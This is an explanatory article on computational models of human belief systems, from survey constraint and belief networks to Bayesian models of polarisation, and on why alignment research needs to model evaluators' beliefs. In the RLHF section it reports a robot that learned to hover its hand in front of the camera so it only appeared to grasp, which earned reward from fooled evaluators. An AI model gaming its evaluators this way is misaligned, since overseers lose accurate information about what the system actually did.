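# Computational models of human belief systems for AI alignment

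## What a belief system is and why AI alignment needs a model of it

A computational model of a human belief system is a formal or learned representation of what a person or group takes to be true, detailed enough to predict what they will say, do or judge. Social scientists use surveys to build networks of opinions that tend to occur together. Cognitive scientists build probability models that link beliefs to their causes, or infer from a person's actions the beliefs that would make those actions sensible. More recently, researchers have prompted or trained large language models to answer questions as a particular person would.

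AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. Much of the training for this relies on people judging what a system has done, and they judge by what they believe happened. When those beliefs are wrong, their judgements give the system wrong information about what they want. Alignment researchers therefore have a reason to model people's beliefs as well as their wishes.

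### Belief, confidence, value and preference

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of mind use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true. A belief in this sense need not involve doubt or reflection. Most adults believe that they have heads, though few ever think about it. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) gives examples that include 2 + 2 = 4, the existence of God, and the capital of New Jersey. People hold beliefs with more or less confidence, which a modeller can write as a probability between 0 and 1.

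A woman buys bottled water because she thinks the old pipes in her street put lead into the tap water. Her belief is that the tap water contains lead, and her degree of confidence in it might be 70 per cent. Her concern for her children's health is a value. Her preference for bottled water over tap is a ranking of options that depends on both the belief and the value. A laboratory test that convinced her the water was free of lead could reverse the preference without changing the value. Her neighbour might hold the same belief with the same confidence and still drink tap water, because his children have left home and he cares more about plastic waste.

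A belief system is a set of beliefs linked so that holding or changing one makes others more or less likely. For example, a resident's belief about lead in her tap water may depend on what she thinks about the age of the houses, the honesty of the water company and the harm that small doses do.

### Constraint: how far one opinion predicts another

The political scientist Philip Converse made these links measurable in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). He defined a belief system as a configuration of ideas and attitudes held together by "constraint". In the static case, constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other opinions from one already known. For example, an observer would guess that an American of the time who opposed expanding Social Security, the public pension scheme, was a conservative who also opposed nationalised industry, federal aid to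 education and a steeply progressive income tax.

Constraint also has a dynamic sense, which is the probability that a change in one idea will force a compensating change in another. Converse imagined a voter who likes both a policy and a party, and then learns that the party has turned against the policy. The voter can like the party less or change position on the policy. Converse defines the attitude that changes as the less central one in that person's belief system.

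Logic supplies little of this constraint. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenues and a healthier budget balance, yet Converse reported that Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be more insistent on tax cuts. He thought the stronger sources were social, with a small minority assembling opinions into packages that others receive as natural wholes. These packages can surprise outsiders. Someone who knew only the Amish would not have guessed that the Shakers, an American religious community, combined plain dress, celibacy and withdrawal from politics with a passion for labour-saving machinery.

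How well one opinion predicts another depends heavily on who holds them. Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the electorate, using similar questions on jobs, schools, housing, foreign aid and other issues. His measure of association is zero when the answers to two questions don't tend to rise or fall together. It averaged 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public between pairs of domestic issues, and 0.25 and 0.11 between a domestic and a foreign issue. The public's views on two domestic issues were therefore slightly less closely associated, on average, than the candidates' views on a domestic and a foreign issue.

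Some links between beliefs were even reversed among the public. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education were more likely than other candidates to favour engagement abroad. Assuming the same of ordinary voters would have given worse predictions than assuming no connection, because their views on the two issues were linked in the opposite direction. A modeller who learns the links from politicians and commentators can expect similar errors when predicting everyone else's beliefs.

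These averages probably understate how coherent the public's opinions were, because random noise in answers to single survey questions weakens correlations. Most of Converse's questions also asked what the government ought to do, so the answers are closer to preferences than to beliefs about fact. His "belief systems" contain both, but a model meant to interpret human judgements has to separate them.

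### Predicting an answer and explaining it

Converse also distinguished knowing which ideas go together from knowing why. Without survey data, he guessed that a large majority of Americans had absorbed the notion that Communists are atheists, and said he would be surprised if more than a quarter even tried to explain the connection. He argued that someone who understands the reasons can make good guesses about links they haven't yet encountered, including how a true believer will respond to a new situation.

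Two kinds of belief model differ in the same way. A predictive model uses what is known about a person to assign a probability to each possible answer, without necessarily representing the person's reasons. An explanatory model also represents the beliefs, and the links between them, that lead the person to an answer.

A model fitted to people's behavior and a model that includes their reasons may do equally well on familiar questions. Suppose one household buys bottled water because it believes the city's pipes contaminate the tap water, and another buys it because it dislikes the taste of chlorine. A model fitted to shopping records predicts both households' purchases perfectly until the city replaces the pipes. The records give no reason to expect the households to behave differently after that, but a model that includes their reasons predicts that the first will go back to tap water and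 the second will not.

One of Converse's respondents called himself a strong Socialist, yet when asked whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, he felt strongly that it should. A model that had learned only that Socialists favour public ownership would have predicted his answer wrongly. He was a Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich, and he was a working man. That reason had no bearing on who should run the power stations. Converse thought it quite clear that the man would have answered differently if the question had mentioned that good Socialists want government intervention. That prediction comes from a model of the man's reasons.

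Explanatory models are harder to support with evidence, because several sets of beliefs can fit the same answers and people's accounts of their own reasons are not always reliable. If Converse was right that people acquire opinions in packages, many opinions have little behind them except that they came with others. A model built to find a reason for every answer will sometimes produce one that the person does not have.

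### What it is to have a belief

Whether a model gets a person's beliefs right depends partly on what a belief is, and modellers rely on two accounts. Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner state in which the mind stores something with a content, such as "the tap water contains lead", and the person acquires, keeps and revises it. On this view, behaviour is evidence of a belief, but a person can have a belief that does not show in their behaviour.

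Interpretationists tie belief to the prediction and explanation of action. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a recent formulation by the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, which says that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If a model predicted and made sense of everything a person did, an interpretationist would say there was nothing more to discover about the person's beliefs, while a representationalist would still want to know whether anything in the person's head matched the model.

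Smolin and Wilder's own experiment shows what the interpretationist account requires in practice. They tested language models, but the method does not depend on that. They treated degree of belief as a latent variable, a quantity that researchers must infer because they cannot observe it directly. For each of 500 patients, they asked a model 16 questions about chronic kidney disease, some about how likely the disease was and others about decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They then inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. Across this and two other domains, the number inferred for the most capable models ordered the remaining answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons.

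The result is meaningful only because Smolin and Wilder required that a higher degree of belief always make the matching decision more likely. Without such a restriction, one number could encode any behaviour, given a flexible enough rule for turning the number into answers. Smolin and Wilder also did not treat any single reply as the belief itself. They note that people, like language models, contradict themselves when a question is reworded, and that the way a researcher asks for a belief can influence the reply. Anyone who infers human beliefs from answers or actions needs similar restrictions and has to justify them.

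### Why the evaluator's beliefs matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards behaviour that human evaluators rate highly or prefer. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to teach simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without a hand-written goal.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced that work, describes the procedure. The system begins by acting at random. A person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. An algorithm then finds the reward function (a rule that scores behaviour) that best explains the person's choices, and the system trains to score well on it. The person then compares more pairs of clips, chosen where the system's estimate of which is better is most uncertain. About 900 choices, which took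 one person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated figure a backflip.

The announcement also describes a failure in which developers wanted a robot to grasp objects, but it learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Evaluators watching the video mistook this for a grasp and rewarded it.

The evaluators rightly wanted the robot to grasp the object, but they falsely believed it had done so. The algorithm did not model that belief. It looked only for a reward function that explained their choices, and a function that rewards appearing to grasp the object explains them better than one that rewards grasping it.

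Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising confidence in the light of evidence, shows how a careful viewer could make this mistake. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the viewer's confidence in the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and P(H | E) is their confidence afterwards. P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | not H) is the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

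In an invented example, H is "the robot has grasped the object" and E is a clip that looks like a grasp. The viewer believes that 10 per cent of attempts succeed, that 90 per cent of real grasps look like grasps on camera, and that 5 per cent of misses do too. The numerator in Bayes' rule is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.135. The clip raises the viewer's confidence from 10 to 67 per cent, so approving it is reasonable. But if the robot has learned to hover in front of the camera so that 60 per cent of its misses look like grasps, the denominator becomes 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the viewer's confidence should be only 14 per cent. A viewer who knows about the hovering and one who doesn't would apply the same rule to the same clip and reach different conclusions, because they have different background beliefs about how the robot produces such clips.

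People do not follow the rule exactly. Smolin and Wilder say that human beliefs are certainly not consistent with the axioms of probability. Modellers use the rule as a baseline against which to measure how actual beliefs change.

OpenAI corrected the robot's behavior by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. In the calculation, this makes the probability that a miss looks like a grasp low again. The fix improved the evaluators' evidence, but it depended on developers who could see that the hand was empty. Formal models of the evaluator's beliefs are meant for cases where developers can't see such errors themselves.

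Such cases may be common in the work that matters most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI systems that do alignment research, and describes tasks on which human judgement of correctness is systematically flawed. Later work has corrected many such errors in science, but the paper argues that alignment cannot count on this, since an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake.

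Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and their co-authors made the general case in 2026. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgement is a critical component at every stage of alignment training: people curate the data, state the preferences, audit the systems and oversee them at work. Yet researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of these judgements. The paper names five bottlenecks that arise when people supervise AI:

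- their judgements are biased and shift with the context
- they hold different values and dispute them
- they can attend to only so much, and get through it only so fast
- they have a limited ability to work out what would have happened had things been different
- they cannot reliably check work that lies beyond their own expertise

A belief model would help with some of these problems more than others. It would help most where evaluators misjudge what a system did or what would follow from it, as they did with the robot hand. It could also help with biased judgement, though part of that problem has little to do with belief. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions context effects, in which an irrelevant extra option changes which of two others people prefer. A belief model can't resolve contested values, because two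 people who agree on every fact can still want different things, and modelling their beliefs doesn't determine whose wishes should count.

A later experiment, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), gives a sense of how fallible the judgements are. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 test items, which included spotting deception and unsafe plans. Committees of three people were right on 62.5 per cent of the items, and Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, on 65.3 per cent. The researchers had picked tasks on which both humans and models make mistakes, so the scores do not describe human judgement in general. Only the committees were right on 12.7 per cent of items and only Sonnet on 15.5 per cent, so their errors overlapped only in part.

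In another condition, the raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 per cent. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The comparison is observational, so seeing Sonnet's answers may not explain the whole drop. If it explains much of the drop, the raters were taking some of their beliefs from the system whose errors they were supposed to catch, and a training process that treated their approval as independent evidence would count some of Sonnet's mistakes twice.

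## Networks and maps of which beliefs go together

Converse's measure of constraint was an average over pairs of survey answers, so it could not show which beliefs the others depend on. To look for those beliefs, researchers represent the answers as a network. Each survey question is a node, and each link is weighted by the strength of the association between the answers to two questions. Researchers then identify the central nodes, which they hope are the beliefs on which the rest depend.

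### From survey answers to a network

The usual measure of association is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Many researchers prefer partial correlations, which measure how much of the association remains after allowing for the answers to other questions. For three questions A, B and C, the partial correlation of A and B given C is

r(AB given C) = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²)]

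Suppose support for gun control correlates at 0.6 with calling oneself a liberal, support for abortion rights correlates with it at 0.5, and the two opinions correlate with each other at 0.3. The partial correlation between the two opinions, controlling for the liberal label, is then zero, because 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. A network of plain correlations would link the two opinions, while a network of partial correlations would link each of them only to the liberal label.

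The sociologists Andrei Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey developed belief network analysis, which uses plain correlations, to decide between two theories of American political opinion (Boutyline 2017, *Theories and Methods for a Cognitive Macro-Sociology of Culture*). One theory, from the linguist George Lakoff, is that people understand government by analogy with the family, so ideas about strict or nurturing parents grow into conservative or liberal politics. The other is that people first acquire a political identity and then use it to choose their opinions. In both theories, opinions develop from one starting belief.

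Boutyline and Vaisey modelled this growth by treating each new belief as a copy of an older one plus a random error. The starting belief has the strongest correlations in total when every other belief is copied directly from it. When beliefs are copied from other copies, the errors accumulate with each step. If the errors are large enough, a belief partway out can have stronger correlations in total than the starting belief.

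They therefore looked for the belief that lies between the others. They gave each link a length of 1 divided by the square of the correlation, so that strong links are short. If two opinions each correlate at 0.5 with political identity and at 0.25 with each other, the direct link between them has length 16 and the route through identity has length 4 + 4 = 8, so the shortest path runs through identity. A node's betweenness is the share of shortest paths, between pairs of other nodes, that pass through it.

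They applied this to 40 measures of political belief from 1,543 respondents to the 2000 American National Election Study. Ideological identity, meaning where people place themselves between liberal and conservative, lay on 35 per cent of the shortest paths. Belief in limited government came next with 12 per cent, and the three questions about raising children had 7 per cent between them. When the researchers resampled the respondents at random 1,000 times, ideological identity was the most central node every time. It also remained the most central when they dropped 12 of the other beliefs at random. When they removed ideological identity itself, no other belief reliably replaced it as the most central.

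This is strong evidence against putting parenting at the centre of these opinions, but weaker evidence that identity produces them. Correlations don't show the direction of cause, so the label could also be central if people formed their opinions one at a time and then picked the label that suited them best.

Which beliefs are most central also depends on the measure. In *An attitude network analysis of post-national citizenship identities*, a study of views on citizenship, the beliefs that citizenship should follow ancestry and that natives should have priority for jobs were the most central by closeness (how short the paths are from a node to all the others). Confidence in the European Union stood out on betweenness (how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes).

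A single network for a whole population may also hide groups that organise their opinions differently. If support for gun ownership went with support for environmental protection among hunters, but with opposition to it among everyone else, the two patterns could cancel out. *The structure of mass political belief systems* recounts how the sociologists Baldassarri and Goldberg sorted American voters into three groups: 33 per cent whose opinions followed the usual left-right pattern, 27 per cent whose opinions in different areas had little connection, and 40 per cent who tended to be on the right economically and on the left socially, or the reverse.

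Boutyline and Vaisey disputed this. They divided their respondents into 44 demographic groups and compared those that differed on one characteristic, such as age or income. Of the correlations statistically significant in both groups, a median of 98.7 per cent had the same sign. Agreement was lowest between black and other respondents (89.5 per cent) and between people who knew a lot and a little about politics (87.4 per cent). They also found that in Baldassarri and Goldberg's results for the third group, only 3 of 48 average correlations across policy areas were negative. On this evidence, American groups differ mainly in how strongly their opinions are correlated. But this comparison leaves out any correlation that is clear in one group and too weak to detect in the other, and a modeller predicting the second group's answers would need to know about those.

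### Attitudes as networks with an energy

Psychologists have also used networks to describe a person's attitude to a single thing. *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes* (Dalege et al., 2016) proposed the Causal Attitude Network model, in which the nodes are the person's beliefs, feelings and behaviours concerning that thing. Some links are causal, as when the belief that snakes are dangerous makes someone afraid of them. Others come from a tendency towards consistency, so someone who thinks that snakes keep nature in balance will tend to think they are useful as well.

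The mathematics comes from the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. Each atom in a magnet points up or down, and neighbouring atoms tend to line up. In an attitude network, x_i is +1 if the person endorses statement i and −1 if they reject it. A whole pattern of answers, x, has an energy

H(x) = − Σ τ_i x_i − Σ ω_ij x_i x_j

and the probability of finding a person in that pattern is

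P(x) = exp(−β H(x)) / Z

Here τ_i is the person's leaning towards or away from statement i when nothing else influences it, and ω_ij is the weight of the link between statements i and j. The second sum counts each pair once. A positive link lowers the energy when the two answers match and raises it when they differ. Patterns with lower energy are more probable, and β sets how strongly energy affects the probabilities. Z is the sum of exp(−β H) over every possible pattern, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

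If two statements have no leanings, a link of 0.5 and β = 1, matching answers have an energy of −0.5 and conflicting answers have an energy of +0.5. The two matching patterns each get a weight of 1.65 and the two conflicting patterns each get 0.61, so the person's answers match 73 per cent of the time. If β doubles, they match 88 per cent of the time.

A later theory of this kind gives these quantities a psychological meaning. Henrik Olsson, who helped develop it, explains in the Santa Fe Institute's *Networks of beliefs theory integrates internal external dynamics* that it represents potential dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) as energy and attention as temperature. Closer attention corresponds to a lower temperature and so to a higher β, which is the inverse of temperature in the formula. Someone who rarely thinks about snakes can hold conflicting beliefs about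 them, but thinking hard about them should make the conflict harder to sustain.

Researchers fit such a network by finding the leanings and links that make the observed answers most probable, usually with a penalty that sets weak links to zero. The tutorial *Network Analysis on Attitudes* (2017) demonstrates this with survey data on attitudes to Barack Obama during the 2012 election. The estimated links resemble partial correlations, since each describes how two answers are related when the others are held fixed.

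A single survey, however, can't distinguish people with strong links who pay little attention from people with weak links who pay a lot. In the formula, β multiplies every link and every leaning, so doubling β while halving all the links and leanings gives exactly the same probabilities. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that several models fit the data equally well. Researchers usually fix β at 1 and treat all differences as differences in links.

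The networks may still help predict what people do. *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions* (2017) reports that attitudes influence voting more when the network is more strongly connected, and that the most central elements in a network have the most influence.

### Links between people and links within one person

Researchers build most of these networks by surveying many people once. The networks show which opinions people tend to hold together, but not whether those opinions are connected in anyone's mind or whether changing one would change the other.

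A pattern across people can even be the opposite of the pattern within a person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practiced more, but any typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Advising typists to speed up because fast typists make fewer mistakes would therefore be bad advice.

In *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, Brandt and Morgan (2021) argue that the standard way of studying political beliefs, a survey taken at one time, mixes differences between people with differences within each person, and that nobody can separate the two afterwards. They examined the problem using surveys that returned to the same people over time, and concluded that comparing people gives limited insight into how one person's beliefs fit together.

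*Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics* (Brandt and Sleegers, 2021) models one person's belief system as a network with causal connections. In its simulations, beliefs in a dense network were more stable because many other beliefs held each one in place. To test predictions like this, researchers need a network for each person.

Cassario and Brandt (2024), in *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems*, measured such networks by asking people how similar or opposed pairs of their own political attitudes and identities are. They ran four studies, each with between 387 and 1,156 Americans, and two of the studies followed people over time. Three results agreed with the theory. Identities such as party membership were more central than positions on issues, people who knew more about politics and were more engaged in it had denser networks, and a person's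 central attitudes changed less over time than their peripheral ones. The simulations had also predicted that people with denser networks would have more stable attitudes overall, but the results on this were mixed.

Identity therefore seems to be central in individuals' belief networks as well as in population networks, at least on average and among Americans recruited online. *What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?* (Brandt and colleagues, 2019) found the same ordering in a survey of New Zealanders. A weakness of the individual networks is that they depend on people's reports of how their attitudes relate. Cassario and Brandt also say that they did not test the theory's causal assumptions, and their paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

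A direct test is to change one attitude and see which others change. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt, in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, did this in two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. They first estimated a network from the whole sample's answers, then used it to predict which other attitudes would shift and by how much. As the title suggests, the network was somewhat useful for predicting these changes. This partly answers the objection that links based on differences between people may not describe changes within a person. Links estimated from a population can be a reasonable first guess about a person, but predicting how a particular person will respond to a correction requires evidence about that person.

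### A map of beliefs built from debate votes

Survey networks cover only the few dozen questions in a survey. In *A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (2024, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*), Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues tried to cover tens of thousands of questions and to place new ones on the map without another survey. Their data came from Debate.org, a website where users argued for or against a proposition and others voted for the side they agreed with.

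The study began with about 69,000 debate titles and used GPT-4 to discard those that did not express a belief, such as "Rap battle". This left 59,986 titles and more than 190,000 votes by 40,280 users. The researchers dropped ties and turned each remaining vote into a sentence. A vote for "Abortion is morally justified" became "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified", and a vote against it became a sentence beginning "I disagree". Many titles concern values more than facts, so "belief" here covers both.

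Next they took S-BERT, a model that converts a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 here) that gives the sentence a position in a space. Sentences with similar meanings start out close together. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own data) so that distances would reflect which beliefs the same people held.

The training used groups of three sentences. One was an anchor, say agreement that abortion is morally justified. The positive example was a belief that users who held the anchor also held, such as support for same-sex marriage. The negative example was either the opposite of the anchor or a belief common among people who held that opposite. For each group the model incurred a loss of

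L = max(d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + 5, 0)

where d is the distance between two positions. If the positive example is 10 units from the anchor and the negative example 12, the loss is 3. Training moves the sentences until the negative example is at least 5 units further away than the positive one, at which point the loss is zero. Each training run used about 1.35 million such groups.

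On debates held out of training, the fine-tuned model placed the positive example closer to the anchor than the negative one 67 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the original model, which is worse than chance. Many negative examples differed from the anchor only in having "disagree" for "agree", and a model that relies on wording would place such sentences close together.

A user's position on the map is the average of the positions of all their known beliefs. On the main axis of the fine-tuned map, self-described Democrats were separate from Republicans, and atheists from Christians, even though the map contained only votes. To predict a user's vote in a new debate, Lee and colleagues placed the "agree" and "disagree" sentences on the map and chose whichever was closer to the user.

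Predictions from the map were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing and 53 per cent for always choosing the side that was more common in the training votes. S-BERT without the fine-tuning scored 56.5 per cent, and Llama 2, a general language model given the user's earlier beliefs as text, scored 54 per cent. The map therefore contains information about which beliefs go together, but for a typical person and debate it is only a little more accurate than a method that ignores the person.

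Some predictions were much better than others. They improved when the model had more of a user's votes, and they were better for religion and philosophy than for sport or jokes. They were worse for users whose beliefs were scattered across the map, as one would expect from the averaging. The average of two distant beliefs is a point between them that may not be close to anything the person believes.

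Lee and colleagues summarised the pattern with a measure they call relative dissonance,

d* = (d_max − d_min) / d_min

where d_min is the user's distance from the closer of the two positions and d_max the distance from the other. If the distances are 10 and 11, d* is 0.1. If they are 10 and 25, it is 1.5. Users chose the closer position about half the time when d* was near 0 and almost always when it was around 1.5, and the probability rose in a straight line between. An overall accuracy of 59 per cent on such a line implies an average d* of only about 0.27, so in most debates the map had little to say about which side a user would take.

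Lee and colleagues say they use "dissonance" broadly, to mean distance, but the word suggests discomfort, which nobody measured. The training put beliefs close together because the same users held them, so the rising line is mainly evidence that these patterns carry over to new debates. People might pick the closer position to avoid conflict with what they already believe, or equally because their friends, church or party hold it.

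Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Zero-Shot Belief Inference in Large Language Models*, tested how well nine small and medium-sized open language models could predict the later votes of 5,712 users of the same website without fine-tuning. They used macro F1, which averages performance on agreeing and disagreeing votes, so a model that always picks the more common side scores poorly. The models averaged 50.5 out of 100 with no information about the user, 56.5 when given the user's earlier beliefs, and 57.8 when also given a demographic profile. The best model reached 63.5. The fine-tuned map scored 59 on the same measure, but with a different selection of users and votes, so the figures are only roughly comparable. These tests do not show how well the much larger models that now exist would do.

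### Giving a language model one opinion

If language models have learned from their training text which beliefs go together, then telling a model one of a person's opinions should improve its guesses about related ones without changing its guesses about unrelated ones. Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Demographics* (2024), using a 2018 survey of 564 Americans. Respondents rated 64 statements on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true", with no neutral option. The statements were about matters of fact, such as whether human activity is warming the globe or whether anyone can talk to the dead.

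An earlier factor analysis had grouped the statements by looking for a small number of latent variables that would account for the correlations among these answers. It found nine, which together accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the correlations. One covered ghosts and other supernatural claims, and another covered partisan issues such as gun control.

Chuang and colleagues chose a seed statement from each of the nine groups, the one most closely tied to the group's factor. They had a language model play each respondent, given the person's demographic profile and answer to one seed statement. They then compared the model's answers on the other 55 statements with the person's own. The table gives the average error in points on the survey's scale.

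| Model | Profile only | Profile and an unrelated opinion | Profile and a related opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 2.16 | 1.60 |

Giving the models a related opinion reduced the error for all four. An unrelated opinion made almost no difference to ChatGPT and made the others worse. To check whether the models were just repeating the rating they had received, the researchers gave the seed opinion both as agreement with a statement and as disagreement with its reverse, so there was no single rating to copy. ChatGPT's error rose only from 1.34 to 1.41.

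The gains varied greatly between groups of statements. ChatGPT's error halved on supernatural beliefs, from 2.58 to 1.26, but fell only from 1.41 to 1.34 on partisan issues, where the other models also gained little. The profile already included the person's political leaning, but this may not explain the small gain from adding one more opinion, since the profile itself had not helped ChatGPT much on these issues. This weakness is disappointing for alignment work because people's disagreements about factual matters in politics are among those an AI system would most need to represent correctly.

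The researchers used the nine factors only to choose the seeds and never showed them to the models, so the links the models relied on must have come from their own training. This makes the method easy to apply to new topics, but it leaves no network to inspect when a prediction is wrong. Chuang and colleagues compared the agents mainly with other versions of the same agents, so their figures do not show whether an agent predicts a person's answers better than the item mean, which is the average human answer to each question.

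### What the links leave out

All of these methods use expressed opinions as evidence and treat the connections among them as common to many people. The debate map makes identical predictions for two users with the same average position, however they reached it. A survey network can include only the opinions the researcher asked about. If people hold two opinions because of a third that the survey left out, the network will show a link between the two, and resampling the existing questions will not reveal the third.

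Even with every relevant question included, the same links between beliefs can fit different reasons for holding them. Two people might use an AI assistant to summarise a contract, and both believe that the assistant is reliable, that its summary is right, and that the contract lets them cancel. The first trusts the assistant, so he accepts the summary and concludes from it that he can cancel. The second has read the cancellation clause herself, so she concludes that the summary is right, and from this that the assistant is reliable.

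In a survey of people like the first who varied somewhat in how much they trusted the assistant, trust in the assistant would be associated with belief in the right to cancel, but this association would disappear among people who took the same view of the summary. A survey of people like the second would show the same pattern. In a partial correlation network, both populations would have a link between the assistant and the summary and another between the summary and the right to cancel, but no direct link between the assistant and the right to cancel.

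Now both learn that the assistant has made serious mistakes with other contracts. He should become less sure that he can cancel, but she has no reason to. If both had rated the summary as accurate, only her rating would have given the assistant's developers any information about the contract.

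## Causal and Bayesian networks of why people hold a belief and how it changes

A survey would not show that one of the two people with the contract relied on the assistant and the other on her own reading. Modellers represent this kind of difference with Bayesian networks. Each node stands for a variable, such as whether a vaccine is safe, and each arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it. A table at each node gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values at the nodes that point to it. In a model of someone's beliefs, these are the person's own probabilities. If the arrows also run from what the person believes are causes to their effects, the network represents how the person explains the facts.

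### A vaccine and the agency that vouches for it

Suppose Nora and Tom each give a new vaccine a 0.5 chance of being safe, and a government agency then announces that it is safe. What the agency says depends on whether the vaccine is safe and on whether the agency is honest, so the network has an arrow from safety to the announcement and another from honesty to the announcement. Nora and Tom agree on the probability of the announcement in each case:

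| | Vaccine is safe | Vaccine is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Agency is honest | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Agency is dishonest | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The bottom row describes an agency that reassures people most often when it has something to hide.

Nora gives the agency a 0.9 chance of being honest. For her, the probabilities of the announcement are

P(announcement | safe) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

P(announcement | unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17

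Since she began at 0.5, Bayes' rule gives her a new confidence of 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.17), or about 0.83. Tom gives the agency only a 0.1 chance of being honest, so for him the two probabilities are 0.54 and 0.73. His confidence that the vaccine is safe falls to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.73), or about 0.43.

Neither of them has made a mistake. A modeller could not have predicted their different reactions from their earlier beliefs about the vaccine, because they differed in what they believed about the agency. With this table, the announcement lowers the confidence of anyone who gives the agency less than about a 0.27 chance of being honest. Repeating the announcement more forcefully would not raise Tom's confidence in the vaccine, but if something first raised his trust in the agency to 0.5, the same announcement would raise that confidence from 0.5 to about 0.61.

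### When the same evidence drives people apart

Belief polarisation occurs when people with opposing beliefs see the same evidence and each becomes more certain of their own view. Many psychologists have treated it as irrational. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) used Bayesian networks to work out when it is.

Jern and colleagues imagined two people who, like Nora and Tom, agree on the arrows and the conditional probability tables. The two can differ only in their confidence about the root nodes, which have no arrows pointing to them. The researchers then compared eight small networks, each containing a hypothesis, some data and at most one other variable. In five of them, every path from a root node to the data passes through the hypothesis. People who share such a network must agree on which hypothesis the data favour, so their beliefs always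 move in the same direction. In the other three, some path reaches the data without passing through the hypothesis, as the arrow from honesty to the announcement does. The beliefs of two people who share one of these networks can move in opposite directions, either apart or towards each other.

Jern and colleagues tested whether this result depends on carefully chosen numbers by filling the three networks with random probabilities, 20,000 times for each of two ways of drawing them. Two simulated people with different starting beliefs moved apart in 4.8 to 11.7 per cent of trials, depending on the network and the method.

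Jern and colleagues also reinterpreted a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that executions deter crime and the other that they don't. Both sides became more convinced of what they already thought. Jern and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought that most experts disagreed with them and that researchers' prejudices influence their results. In the paper's example, Alice thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the death penalty deters crime and a 0.2 probability that most experts believe it does. A study finds the truth 90 per cent of the time if the experts are right, and half the time if they are wrong. Alice can easily explain the study that contradicts her as the work of misguided experts, and after she reads both studies her confidence in deterrence rises to about 0.88. Bob starts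 with the probabilities reversed, at 0.2 for deterrence and 0.8 for most experts believing in it, and his confidence in deterrence falls to about 0.12.

Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants reasoned like this. They offer a second network for the same experiment, in which people hold beliefs about how strong the deterrent effect is and dismiss the less plausible result as noise. Both networks predict that supporters who read the favourable study first should have become less confident after reading the unfavourable one, but they became slightly more confident. The original paper reported no measure of variation, so we can't tell whether this was chance. Since two different sets of reasons can explain most of the results, and bias could too, observing that people polarised doesn't show why they did.

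For a cleaner test, Jern and colleagues asked 417 people online which of two classes of disease an invented patient was more likely to have. Each class contained two diseases. The experiment had the same design as the following example but more lopsided numbers. Suppose past cases give the two diseases in class Y probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25, and the two in class L probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, so class Y starts at 0.65. A test identifies the right disease 70 per cent of the time and each wrong one 10 per cent of the time. If one test points to the more common Y disease and another to the rarer L disease, the second result is probably wrong, and the probability of class Y rises to 0.82. If the tests point to the other two diseases, it falls to 0.50, although participants again see one result for each class. A control group saw tests that identified only the class.

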